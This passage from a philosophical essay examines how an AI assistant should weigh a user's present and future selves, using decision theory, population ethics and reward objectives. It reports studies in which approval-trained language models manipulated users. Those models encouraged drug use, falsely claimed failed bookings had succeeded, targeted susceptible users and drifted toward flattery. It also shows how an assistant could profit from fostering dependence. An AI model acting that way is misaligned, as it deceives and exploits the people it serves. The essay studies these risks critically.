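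Deborah would be glad either way, so predicted gladness cannot tell her which option she must take. Harman denies that this makes both options reasonable, because one of them is clearly worse at the time of choosing. She also rejects the idea that we should pick whatever will make us *most* glad. She imagines a mother of four who is only just coping and knows that a fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If the mother has the child, she will find the thought of its not existing unbearable, whereas if she doesn't, she will be mildly glad to have been sensible. Picking whatever will make her most glad would therefore favour the worse choice, because love produces stronger feelings than prudence does.

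Predicted gladness is still useful as evidence. Harman expects to be glad that she worked on her paper, because working is the better option, and that is also why she should do it. The evidence loses its force if the gladness will be unreasonable, rest on misleading information, come from attachment to someone, or come from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been.

Suppose that 90% of the people helped by a piece of advice later approve of it, as do 30% of those harmed by it. Approval is then three times as likely if the advice helped as if it harmed, so it is evidence that the advice helped. If the adviser learns to win approval from 90% of both groups, approval is no longer evidence either way, even if everyone who approves is sincere.

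The philosopher Caspar Hare suggested to Harman the simpler rule that nobody can justify an act by a fact that depends on performing it. Harman doubted that this rule covers every case. A right action might leave everyone who performs it reasonably wishing they hadn't, and everyone who avoids it glad. People would then later prefer to have avoided the action whatever they did, and that preference would still be a bad reason to avoid it. Harman left open whether such cases exist. If they do, later approval can mislead even when the act did not produce it.

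### Making a desire in order to satisfy it

A defender of later approval can reply that Harman treats gladness only as evidence about something else. On a desire-satisfaction theory of well-being, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Satisfying her desires is then part of what makes the choice good, and it should not matter that the choice created those desires.

Parfit tested this idea in *Reasons and Persons* with an addictive drug. He would inject you with it, and from then on you would wake every morning with a very strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injections would give you any pleasure, and the desire would be painful only if it went unsatisfied for an hour. He would give you as much of the drug as you needed for the rest of your life. If we just add up satisfied desires, he has done you an enormous favour. Parfit found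 this hard to believe. He suggested that a better theory would count only preferences about one's life as a whole, and most of us would prefer a life without the addiction. That helps with the drug, since even an addict may wish she had never started, but not with the Mara who relies on her assistant, because she endorses her life as a whole.

Christoph Fehige went further in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998). Suppose we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red, and give Kate a pill that makes her wish for that tree to be red. Fehige thought we have done nothing for Kate. On his view, which he called antifrustrationism, creating a desire and then satisfying it is no better than not creating it at all. Only frustrated desires affect how good things are, by making them worse.

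The view would also explain the procreation asymmetry, which Jan Narveson first discussed in 1967. Many people think we have a strong reason not to create a child who would be miserable, but little or no reason to create a child just because it would be happy. Narveson argued that the miserable child would have a justified complaint, whereas a happy child who never exists can't complain. Timothy Sprigge replied that if creating a miserable child gives it a reason to complain, creating a happy one gives it a reason to be grateful. Philip Li proposes in an abstract on PhilArchive that similar asymmetries exist elsewhere, including in our reasons to look after our own interests.

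For Mara, antifrustrationism removes most of the appeal of reliance, because she wouldn't benefit from the assistant giving her a new want and then satisfying it every evening. But the view also discounts much of what she would gain by moving, since she doesn't yet want many of the things she would love about her life abroad. Similarly, a teacher who gives a child a love of music would benefit her only by meeting wants she already had. The consequences are harsher still for whole lives, because the view implies that a happy life with one unfulfilled wish is worse than no life. Few people accept this, so most need some way to distinguish giving someone a craving for a drug from giving her a love of music.

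The question resembles an older debate about adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to the options they have. The usual example is the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Critics often hold that satisfying such preferences does little for the person. In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2017), Rosa Terlazzo argues instead that when a transformative experience has given someone an adaptive preference, what the person now wants may be better for them than what they would otherwise have wanted. On her account, the preference can still be objectionable from the point of view of the person's earlier self, who had good reason to avoid the experience.

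This defence of the later self is more modest than the one that began this section, and more plausible. If Mara already relies on her assistant, Terlazzo's argument gives the assistant a reason to take her present wants seriously and not to upend her life for the sake of someone she used to be, but no reason to draw her into that life in the first place.

### Training on approval

In the dynamic-reward model, the rule becomes what Carroll and colleagues call the final-reward objective. The assistant chooses the policy with the highest value of

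$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R_{\theta_H}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + \dots + R_{\theta_H}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)\right]$$

This objective scores every step by the values the user holds at the end, $\theta_H$, including steps taken before she held them. The formula differs from the initial-reward objective only in the subscript, but the assistant can influence $\theta_H$, while her initial values $\theta_0$ are fixed before it starts. The assistant can therefore raise its score either by improving her life or by changing how she will judge her life.

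The objective handles some earlier cases well. It favours nudging tired Diana to exercise, and it does not reward the assistant for turning Derek into a poet who hates being one. But it also favours turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because only the resulting Bob's approval counts. Carroll and colleagues note that manipulating him is optimal under this objective even for an assistant that plans only one step ahead.

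They also argue that RLHF resembles the final-reward objective, because people compare a model's answers after reading them. The model can gain by persuading its judges, whether by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving things out. The resemblance is loose, since the judge has usually just read a reply rather than lived with the advice for years. *Position* (2026), which argues for language models optimised for well-being, criticises RLHF for relying on single-session ratings, which favour whatever makes people feel better immediately. Such training therefore keeps the incentive to influence the judge but lacks the main advantage of hindsight, knowing how things turned out.

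Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this incentive by repeatedly training a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use in therapy conversations and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. In another setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model learned to play down the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues call that setting unrealistic, but it is the closest to Mara's case because the advice led to the experience that produced the approval.

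In a later experiment, only 2% of the therapy users were susceptible, meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change. Filtering the worst conversations out of the training data often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and instead began talking users out of the trip.

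In a follow-up that complicates the result, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models in adapted versions of three of these settings, where half the users were susceptible. Larger models exploited susceptible users less in the therapy setting, but more in the advice setting, where users took the same kind of question to a general-purpose chatbot, and in the politics setting. Telling the chatbot in the advice setting that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and exploitation. The larger models seemed better at heeding explicit warnings that a user was vulnerable and at noticing from a user's tone that she wanted approval. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for today's leading models.

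Eshuijs and colleagues also found that models could earn high ratings without doing harm, for example by asking the user questions. This fits Harman's account, because both good and bad advice can earn a high rating, so the rating alone does not show which the user received.

Real people's ratings are less corrupting than the simulated ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human judgements about chatbot answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and often where agreement was appropriate. When users made moral claims that were wrong, the margin rose to 23.4 points in one collection, where members of the public voted on answers. In another, which sampled annotators from five countries, people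 slightly preferred the less agreeable answer in such cases.

A personal assistant is closer to the first of those collections, since its own users are the judges. It also has information about them. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a user's profile directly before her question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a commercial chatbot, describes a related problem with thumbs-up ratings. Users tended to give them at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and compliments, so a model trained to predict the ratings came to favour flattery. The developers did not train the chatbot directly on these predictions and used them only to help rank candidate answers.

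### Mara under later approval

If the rule only requires Mara to be glad afterwards, all three courses pass, because every resulting self ranks its own life first. This is the indeterminacy Paul and Sunstein describe. The final-reward objective breaks the tie by choosing the life rated highest by the self who ends up living it. Reliance is rated 10 and moving 9, so the assistant draws her into relying on it.

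The result depends on how we measure approval. If we measure how much each later self thinks the assistant improved her life, Mara should move. The self who relies on the assistant would rate staying, the life she would have had if the assistant had done nothing, at 4 and her own life 6 points higher. The self who moved would rate staying at 2 and her own life 7 points higher. Harman's objection applies to both measures, because the mother of four would be gladder to have a fifth child by either one.

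Reliance also meets several of Harman's conditions for distrusting gladness. The Mara who rates it 10 is attached to the assistant, can no longer identify with the woman who wanted friends and decisions of her own, and has heard about her life mainly from the assistant whose work she is judging. An assistant following the objective would have no reason to correct any of this, and it could raise her rating further by deepening her attachment. The objective also ignores her present self's rating of that life, which is 2, so the assistant would make the same choice if that rating were −100.

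## Counting every self along the way

An assistant ignores the Mara who might have loved living abroad if it defers to her present self, and the Mara who dreads depending on it if it serves whichever self it produces. The obvious compromise is to count both selves. Pettigrew (2018) worked out a detailed version in *Choosing for Changing Selves* while trying to decide whether to adopt a child. He had struggled with this for over a decade, partly because he expected parenthood to change what he valued.

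### A person as a group

Pettigrew treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), a summary for a general audience, he explains that the present self decides for the whole group until it hands that power to the next self. Since its decisions affect the other selves, it must take their values into account, much as a government must consider citizens who disagree with it.

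He calls a self's ratings by its own values its local utilities. In his view a person should choose by her global utilities, which are weighted averages of the local ones. The global utility of a possible life $L$ is

$$U(L) = \alpha_1 U_1(L) + \alpha_2 U_2(L) + \dots + \alpha_n U_n(L)$$

Here $U_i(L)$ is the rating that self $i$ gives to the whole of that life, and the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. Only the selves who exist in a life count toward its score. If she is unsure which life a choice will lead to, she calculates the expected value using her present beliefs about the probabilities. Pettigrew thinks her other selves can't object to that, because they all want true beliefs and her present ones are her best attempt at them. They could object if she used only her present values.

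His main example is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She now rates police work at 3 and conservation at 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and will rate police work at 10. If she goes into conservation, her values will stay as they are. Suppose she ignores her past selves and gives her present self a weight of $\alpha$ and her future self a weight of $1-\alpha$. Police work then scores $3\alpha + 10(1-\alpha)$ and conservation scores 5, so she should join the police if $\alpha$ is below 5/7.

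Pettigrew averages ratings because rankings leave out how strongly each self feels. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can always keep a preference that everyone shares, avoid letting one person dictate the result, and order any two options using only how individuals order those two. Pettigrew finds the third condition implausible. It excludes how many other options someone ranks between two careers, which is a rough clue to how much more she wants the higher-ranked one, though ratings are a better clue.

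For Mara, let $w$ be the weight on her present self and $1-w$ the weight on the self that results. Staying scores 6 for any $w$, since both selves in that life rate it 6. Moving scores $5w + 9(1-w)$, or $9 - 4w$. Relying on the assistant scores $2w + 10(1-w)$, or $10 - 8w$.

| Weight on the present self | Stay | Move | Rely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 8.6 | 9.2 |

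Staying ranks first if $w$ is above 0.75, moving ranks first if it is between 0.25 and 0.75, and relying ranks first if it is below 0.25. So she can't use the method to decide until someone has chosen the weight.

### Setting the weights

Pettigrew thinks Mara must normally give every self at least some weight, because she is choosing for all of them. She can ignore a self whose values she finds morally abhorrent, as someone who now thinks eating meat is seriously wrong can ignore the past self who enjoyed it. She may owe more weight to a past self whose sacrifices benefit her today, or to future selves whom the decision will affect especially strongly.

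Beyond that, she has a good deal of freedom. She may divide the weight as equally as her obligations allow, or she may give less to a self she hardly recognises as herself, just as people may favour themselves and their families over strangers. Mara probably finds the woman who relies on an assistant to be alien but not abhorrent, so she could give that woman a low weight, though not zero.

Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that this freedom leaves the theory with little practical guidance. She discusses Fernando, who can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension to charity. Once retired, he would rather spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks Fernando can reasonably favour his present self, to whom he is psychologically closer, and sign up. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will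 later prefer the charity. By the same reasoning, she should buy the portraits, although her later values seem morally better. Pettigrew could reply that better values deserve more weight, but his theory can accommodate almost any such addition. Burri still recommends the book, because she doubts decision theory can do much better.

Carroll and colleagues raise two further difficulties. If a person chooses new weights at every decision, even reasonable weights can lead her to start plans that she later abandons. It is also unclear how to separate the weights from the ratings. When Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100, his rating may already reflect how little he cares about being a contented conspiracy theorist. A low weight on the later Bob would then count the same attitude twice.

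### A test for nudges

Pettigrew uses global utilities to repair the test that judges a nudge by whether people are glad of it. In his version, a nudge is legitimate only if the person favours it according to their global utilities both before and after the nudge.

This approach handles the Unhappy Parent case, in which a man prefers parenthood both before and after adopting, but adopting lowers his rating of his own life from 120 to 12. Suppose he gives his present self three times the weight of his future self. His present self rates life as a parent at 128, so adopting scores three quarters of 128 plus a quarter of 12, which is 99. Remaining childless scores 120, because his values don't change in that life. The nudge to adopt therefore fails the test, as Pettigrew thinks it should.

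With the same weights, the nudge in the Happy Parent case passes the test. Parenthood scores three quarters of 8 plus a quarter of 128, or 38, against 12 for remaining without children. This is awkward, since Pettigrew had used that case to show that the original test was too permissive. The nudge would fail only if the man gave his present self more than 29/30 of the weight. Pettigrew's defence is that the nudge must now serve the man's own way of weighing his selves before the nudge, so his delight afterwards is no longer enough.

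The test also compares a nudge only with what the person would otherwise have done. Mara would otherwise have stayed, which scores 6. If $w$ is 0.4, moving scores 7.4 and relying on the assistant scores 6.8, so beforehand she would favour either nudge over staying. She would also favour whichever nudge she received afterwards, provided she then gave more than half the weight to the self she had become. An assistant could therefore draw her into relying on it and pass the test, although moving would have been better by her own weights.

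### Letting each self judge its own time

A designer could avoid choosing weights by letting each self judge the part of life that it lives through. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward objective. The assistant chooses the policy with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)\right]$$

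The subscript on $R$ now changes with every step. Unlike the myopic objective, this one adds up the ratings over all $H$ steps. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning approximate this objective, because they usually count each click as a reward from the user at the moment of clicking.

Counting every self can favor turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though he objects beforehand. Before the change, he rates each step of being left alone at 10. Showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 at the first step, when he objects, and +100 at each later step, when he approves. Over two steps, this totals 0, compared with 20 for leaving him alone. Over three steps, it totals 100, compared with 30. Changing him remains the best policy over any longer period, because his original objection counts only once.

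Pettigrew's method can give a different answer because each self rates the whole life. Over a hundred steps, the original Bob would rate life as a conspiracy theorist at −10,000 and the later Bob would rate it at +10,000. With equal weights on the two selves, that life scores 0, while a life in which the system leaves him alone scores 1,000. The real-time objective ignores what the original Bob thinks about the last ninety-nine steps.

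One might reply that if Bob really dreads this future, his first rating should be far lower than −100, and should fall further as the future gets longer. Carroll and colleagues answer that the later Bob could raise his own ratings in response, and each would keep adjusting his ratings to outweigh the other's. Pettigrew avoids this by using the selves' true ratings instead of the ones they report, but a system that learns from feedback has only the reported ratings.

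Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general theorem for models with finitely many states and actions, no chance events and two possible sets of values. The user starts with the first set, acquires the second only if the system takes a particular influencing action, and can never change back. Suppose some policy earns a higher long-run average reward per step after the change than any policy that avoids the change. Then, over a long enough horizon, every optimal policy under the real-time objective influences the user.

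In the proof, reaching the new values takes a limited number of steps, so the user's losses on the way don't affect the long-run average. If the average afterwards is higher by more than some amount $\varepsilon$, then over a sufficiently long horizon $H$ the influencing policy's total is higher by more than $\varepsilon H$. The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he returns to his old values when the system leaves him alone, but the same arithmetic explains his case.

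Suppose Mara's present self lives through the first period of whichever course the assistant takes, and the resulting self lives through the rest.

| Periods | Stay | Move | Rely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 14 | 12 |
| 3 | 18 | 23 | 22 |
| 4 | 24 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 | 30 | 41 | 42 |

Dividing each total by the number of periods gives the earlier formulas with $w$ equal to $1/H$. So the real-time objective does set a weight on the present self, which shrinks as the horizon grows. Staying scores highest over one period, and moving scores highest over two or three. Moving and relying tie at four, and relying scores highest from five onwards. If the change took two years instead of one period, relying would score highest over any horizon longer than eight years. An engineer who lengthens the horizon to stop a system from serving clickbait would also reduce the weight on the user's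 present self, perhaps without realising it.

### Do different selves use the same scale?

All these sums assume that the utilities of Mara's different selves are on the same scale. Pettigrew treats utilities as measures of how strongly a self desires something, and describes a standard way to measure them using gambles. The present Mara rates staying at 6, moving at 5 and relying at 2. If those numbers are right, she should be indifferent between moving for certain and a gamble with a 75% chance of staying and a 25% chance of relying, since the gamble is also worth 5 on average.

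A self's preferences among gambles show how its ratings relate to each other, but they don't fix the scale. Averaging two selves' ratings without a common scale would be like averaging a Celsius temperature with a Fahrenheit one. Pettigrew argues that selves of the same person can share a scale, and cites Briggs (2015) for the opposing view.

One option he considers, the Zero-One Rule, gives every self's worst outcome 0 and its best outcome 1. Among Mara's three lives, staying then scores 1, because both selves in that life rank it first. Moving scores $1 - 0.25w$ and relying scores $1 - w$, so staying now wins whenever the present self has any weight. The rule removes the advantage the relying self seemed to gain by rating its life at 10, but it would also remove a real difference if that self did care more.

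Another option, matching intervals, matches the units of two selves' scales by finding differences in value that they would feel equally strongly. That alone would not settle Mara's case. Adding 3 to every rating by the relying self would leave the differences between its ratings unchanged, but it would raise the score for relying by $3(1-w)$ without raising the scores for the other two lives. We also need to know how good each self finds its life, in addition to how much it prefers that life to the others.

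Comparing levels in this way can even override a preference that all the selves share. Carroll and colleagues describe a user who rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0 before a change, and inaction at 25 and influence at 20 after it, so both selves prefer inaction. Yet over three steps, inaction scores 15, while influencing the user twice and then stopping scores 0 plus 20 plus 25, or 45. They regard this as a reason to distrust the objective, since maximizing it means doing what neither self prefers.

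Pettigrew's verdict on the Unhappy Parent has the same structure. The man prefers parenthood at every stage, but the weighted average still rules it out because he would rate his life so much higher without children. Anyone who accepts that verdict lets comparisons of rating levels override unanimous preferences, so they need a further reason to reject the verdict in the other case. The reason might be that an AI system is doing the influencing, but the ratings don't reflect that.

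### Selves that never exist

When Pettigrew's method scores the life in which Mara relies on the assistant, it includes the rating she would give that life while living it, but not the rating of 1 she would give it if she had moved abroad. This resembles the question in population ethics of whether the interests of merely possible people count.

Suppose that only selves who exist or will exist count, and that Mara's present and resulting selves have equal weight. If she moves, those two selves' average ratings are 7 for moving, 4 for staying and 1.5 for relying on the assistant. If she relies on the assistant, the averages are 6 for relying, 5 for staying and 4 for moving. If she stays, they rate staying highest. Whichever option she chooses, the two selves together favour it, so the rule has the same problem as asking Mara afterwards whether she is glad of her choice.

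Counting all four selves equally for every life avoids this. Moving then averages 5, staying 4.5 and relying 3.75. But the result then depends on how many options are available. If the assistant found a second way of making Mara dependent, leading to another self with the same ratings, relying would average 5, ahead of moving at 4.6 and staying at 4.4. The more ways an assistant has to make someone dependent, the more dependent selves are counted, and the higher relying on it scores.

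Pettigrew's method avoids that problem but has another when some lives contain more selves than others. He acknowledges that making the weights add up to 1 is then implausible, for the same reason that average utilitarianism is. That theory ranks populations by their average well-being, so adding happy people can lower a population's rank if they are slightly less happy than the rest. Likewise, if a life's only self rates it at 8, and the two selves in a longer version rate that version at 8 and 7, the equally weighted average falls to 7.5, so the extra years of a good life would count against it.

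### When the assistant does the weighing

Comparing a person to a group can also seem to treat her future selves as strangers. Mara will become whoever her choice produces, whereas a legislator who raises a tax on farmers does not become a farmer. When she thinks about moving abroad, she tries to imagine living there, and doesn't usually feel that she is settling a dispute between other people. Pettigrew could reply with his observation that we often criticise people who fail to save for retirement as selfish or callous, as if they had wronged someone else.

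The objection has less force when an assistant is choosing, because the assistant is a third party to all of Mara's selves. But this also removes Pettigrew's reason for letting the chooser favour the present, which is that the present self is the chooser's own. If the assistant tried to be impartial by weighting each self according to how long it lasts, it would be following the real-time objective again, and over a long horizon it would make Mara dependent.

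It could use Mara's own weights instead, as Pettigrew's test requires of a government. He suggests inferring them from what people say and from their past choices. If Mara says she can't recognise herself in a woman who leaves every decision to an assistant, she probably gives that woman little weight. But many people have never settled how much their future selves should count. For them, Pettigrew would allow a nudge only with strong evidence that the person would, on reflection, set her weights in its favour. That evidence could be statistics about people like her.

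Without such evidence, he thinks the nudge is wrong because of the power involved. He compares a government that shapes its citizens' aims in this way to one that puts party propaganda in schools, and he extends the point to any actor with very significant power over someone's life. An assistant that Mara consults every day could have such power. His objection doesn't depend on the nudge violating her autonomy. On one common account, people are autonomous if they endorse their aims after reflecting on how they acquired them, and Mara might well do that afterwards.

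The assistant could also change her weights without changing any of her ratings. Suppose $w$ starts at 0.8, and the assistant spends a year encouraging her to identify with the woman who would depend on it, until $w$ falls to 0.2. The present Mara still rates the life of relying on it at 2. But by her own weights, her best choice has changed. It was staying, which scored 6 when relying scored 3.6. Now it is relying, which scores 8.4, just ahead of moving at 8.2. If the assistant then nudged her into dependence, she would favour the nudge both before and after.

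## Judging the life by standards that do not depend on the user's preferences

An assistant that can change Mara's ratings, or the weights she gives her different selves, can make almost any outcome pass a test based on those ratings and weights. It can't do this when the standard doesn't depend on what she wants. For example, if close friendships make a life better, then a life without them is worse in that respect, even if Mara has stopped missing them.

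### Comparing lives, whoever leads them

Parfit proposed a standard of this kind for the non-identity problem. Under his Same Number Quality Claim, or Q, if the same number of people would ever live in each of two outcomes, the worse outcome is the one whose people have the lower quality of life, even if they are entirely different people. When the numbers are equal, Q counts against Depletion even if Depletion harms no one.

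Each of the assistant's three courses results in one Mara, so a designer could compare those three lives in the same way. Q would not apply if one course took her through more selves than another. Parfit thought we needed a wider theory for cases with different numbers of people. The obvious candidate, adding up everyone's well-being, implies that an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

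Parfit also asked whether it matters that no particular person is worse off. Suppose a health service can afford only one of two programmes. One would test pregnant women for a condition that disables the child but is easily treated. The other would test women before they conceive for an untreatable condition that causes the same disability, and advise those who have it to wait two months, by which time it always disappears. Either programme would mean 1,000 fewer disabled children a year. If the service cancels the pregnancy tests, some people will be disabled whom it could have cured, whereas the people born disabled because it cancelled the other tests would otherwise never have existed.

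Parfit judged the programmes equally worthwhile. The people in one group could have been cured, but that does not make their lives worse than those in the other group. He called this the No-Difference View. For assistants, this view implies that turning a user into someone who lives badly is as bad as letting an unchanged user live equally badly, if a better life was available in both cases. We would not need to know whether the change produced a different self.

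Many people hold a middle view on which it does matter, because a bad effect counts for less when it is worse for nobody. Wilkinson (2024) points out in *The Two-Tier Problem* that it is hard to know how much less, and hard to tell which kind of choice some cases involve. Mara's case is plainly hard to classify. David Heyd takes the opposite view to Parfit's. He extends the non-identity argument to "biographical identity" within one life, and concludes that adults do nothing wrong when they raise a child under one such identity, even if another would have been more advantageous. His reason is that the other upbringing would have replaced the child rather than benefited it.

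In his last paper, Parfit kept the No-Difference View but called his earlier appeal to impersonal principles "a bad mistake". Many people had rejected Q because they thought that morality, where it concerns well-being, should concern how things go for people. He now argued that causing someone to have a good life benefits that person, even though never existing would not have been worse for them. In a case like Deborah's, conceiving now benefits the child she has, but less than waiting would have benefited a different, healthy child. Under Parfit's Wide Principle, one of two outcomes is in one way worse if it benefits people less than the other would have benefited the people in it. So the assistant might have benefited the Mara who relies on it by giving her a life worth living, and might still have done wrong by not bringing about a Mara with a better life.

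### Caring for whoever the user becomes

Hare (2007), in *Voices from another world*, keeps the idea of owing something to someone, but attaches the duty to a role. His example is Tess, a state safety officer who makes drivers wear seat belts, which makes injuries in accidents less severe. A critic points out that accidents depend on split-second timing. If the drivers hurt last year had not spent a few seconds fastening their belts, most of them would never have crashed, so Tess has made things worse for them. Hare replies that her job was to make things better for the accident victims, whoever they turned out to be. Philosophers call concern for whoever fits a description *de dicto*, and concern for a particular individual *de re*.

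A mother can similarly owe a good start to "her child", whichever child that turns out to be, and an assistant can owe a good life to "whoever Mara becomes". Parfit doubted this move. He compared it to praising a general for always making sure his side wins, when the general might do so by switching sides whenever he is about to lose. An assistant can likewise ensure that its user is satisfied by replacing her with someone easier to satisfy. Parfit argued that this new sense of "her child" needs a new moral principle to support it. "Whoever Mara becomes" is less strained, because it refers to the same human being throughout. If she also remains the same self, a worse life is worse for her and no new principle is needed.

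As *Defending the de dicto approach to the non-identity problem* (Räsänen, 2023) explains, David Boonin objected that Tess's duty can be read in two ways. She might have to ensure that whoever crashes suffers less harm, or that whoever crashes ends up healthier. Only the first reading is plausible, since nobody would praise her for redirecting accidents towards healthier drivers. But solving the non-identity problem requires the second, because the problem involves comparing how well different children end up. Applied generally, the second reading would oblige a doctor with more applicants than she can take to accept the healthiest, so that "her patients" did as well as possible.

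Räsänen answers that the doctor's task is to provide benefits, while choosing which child to have is more like protecting someone from harm, and that the second reading is right for cases of protection. This distinction would not help much with an assistant, whose work is mostly to provide benefits. A better reply is that the sick people the doctor turns away exist and go untreated, whereas the selves Mara might have become without the assistant's help do not go without anything. Boonin's objection would still apply to a company that raised its users' average well-being by turning away unhappy customers.

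### What makes a life better

Neither Q nor Hare's proposal specifies what counts as a good life. Parfit noted that "worse off" could refer to happiness, standard of living or quality of life more broadly. If the term meant "less satisfied by her own standards", Q would favour the Mara who relies on her assistant and rates her life at 10. The designer needs a theory of well-being that doesn't simply repeat her ratings.

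Hedonists hold that a life is better the more pleasure and the less suffering it contains. Objective list theorists hold that several things, such as friendship, achievement and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. Suppose an observer who knows all the facts scores a typical year of each of Mara's lives on four goods, separately from her own ratings.

| Good | Stay | Move | Rely |
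|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Close relationships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Achievement | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Self-direction | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 27 | 15 |

A hedonist would say the assistant should draw her into relying on it. Someone who counts all four goods equally would say it should encourage her to move abroad. If close relationships count more than twice as much as each of the other goods, she should stay home. Reliance comes first only if pleasure counts more than five times as much as each of the others. The list therefore provides fairly secure grounds for rejecting dependence, but the choice between home and abroad depends on weights about which reasonable people disagree.

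They can also disagree about what belongs under each heading. The observer gave reliance a 2 for close relationships because Mara has lost touch with her friends. If her bond with the assistant counted as a close relationship and scored 9, the total for reliance would rise to 22, which would still be the lowest, but only narrowly.

### When a large change is worth it

A standard that doesn't depend on a person's preferences can recommend that they become a very different person. Hawkins (2019), in *Well-Being, the Self, and Radical Change*, describes Sharon, a painter with recurrent depression who has come to see her illness as something she must endure to have her talent. A drug would end the depression, but it would also alter her personality, and she would give up art. She would find other work just as fulfilling, form lasting relationships and later consider taking the drug an excellent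 decision. Sharon doesn't want the drug, but Hawkins thinks it would be good for her.

Hawkins explains this with her future-based reasons view, on which a person has most self-interested reason to choose whatever leads to the future with the greatest net welfare for her. How good that future is for her depends on what she and the world will be like then, not on what she wants now, used to want or would want if fully informed. The view can be combined with different theories of welfare, including hedonism, objective list theories and theories based on what a person appreciates at the time. On a theory of the last kind, the Mara who relies on her assistant might be doing very well.

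The framework seems to recommend too much change. Hawkins imagines Chloe, whose life is going fairly well. A scientist offers to erase her memories and values and give her the personality most likely to lead to a good life. Most people think she should refuse. Hawkins doubts that we can distinguish Chloe's case from Sharon's by saying that the person who woke up would not be Chloe, since Sharon might also count as a new self after taking the drug.

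She appeals instead to the losses that come with radical change. Someone who changes radically may lose her friends, career and projects, and need years to build new ones. The later gains must make up for that period and still exceed what she could have had with less change. They are more likely to do so if she is young or, like Sharon, lacks lasting relationships in her present life.

These losses can reverse Mara's result. With the four goods weighted equally, an average year is worth 6 at home and 6.75 abroad once she has settled. If her first two years abroad are worth only 3 each, she is 6 points behind at the end of them and gains 0.75 a year after that. She needs eight more years to catch up, so the move is worth it only if she lives abroad for more than ten years in total.

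Hawkins also observes that radical change would be advisable more often under simple hedonism than under other theories. On this view, a person need not rebuild a circle of friends after such a change and can turn to pleasures that are easier to get. Talking with an assistant available every evening is one such pleasure, and Mara could enjoy it from the first day. Hawkins takes the fact that easy pleasures would suffice as a further reason to doubt simple hedonism.

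### What the user's ideal self would want

A third account of well-being sets aside the user's actual preferences and uses her informed ones, the preferences of an ideal version of her. In the dynamic-reward model, this is one way to fill in what Carroll and colleagues call the privileged-reward objective, which scores every step by a single set of values $\theta^*$ that the designer regards as correct:

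$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R_{\theta^*}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + \dots + R_{\theta^*}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)\right]$$

Their example is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Under this proposal, an AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, to the extent that their wishes then agreed. A personal assistant would do the same for one user.

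The assistant can't raise its score by changing $\theta^*$, as it can under the final-reward objective. But someone has to choose $\theta^*$, and informing each of Mara's four selves might produce four informed selves who still disagree. The ideal self may also be someone Mara could never become. Carroll and colleagues leave such unreachable states out of their model and note that including them would require further value judgements. A designer could not check a guess about the ideal Mara by asking her.

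Even if the designer chooses $\theta^*$ well, the user may not come to hold the values it represents. Suppose the designer decides that Derek would ideally want what he originally wanted, which was to be a poet. The best policy is then the same as under the initial-reward objective, and it again destroys his ambition. The reward function scores what happens in the world and what the assistant does, but has no term for the values Derek holds at the time. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions also score changes from one set of values to another. The ideal Derek's reward function could then penalize the loss of his ambition, but the assistant would also have a reason to push the actual Derek towards the values its designer prefers.

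### Paternalism

An assistant that applies a list of goods may conclude that Mara is wrong about her own life. If it acts on that conclusion against her wishes, it treats a competent adult like a child. Dworkin says we should defer to people because each of us is responsible for shaping a life by our own values, and that reason applies even when the list is correct.

One reply is that a theory of what is good for someone does not give anyone else permission to bring it about. Hawkins's argument concerns only what Sharon has self-interested reason to do. A friend who accepts it could urge Sharon to try the drug, but the argument would not justify slipping it into her coffee. Likewise, an assistant could use a list to decide which options to mention to Mara and leave the decision to her. This answers much of the objection but not all of it, because choosing which options to mention for years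 already gives an assistant considerable influence.

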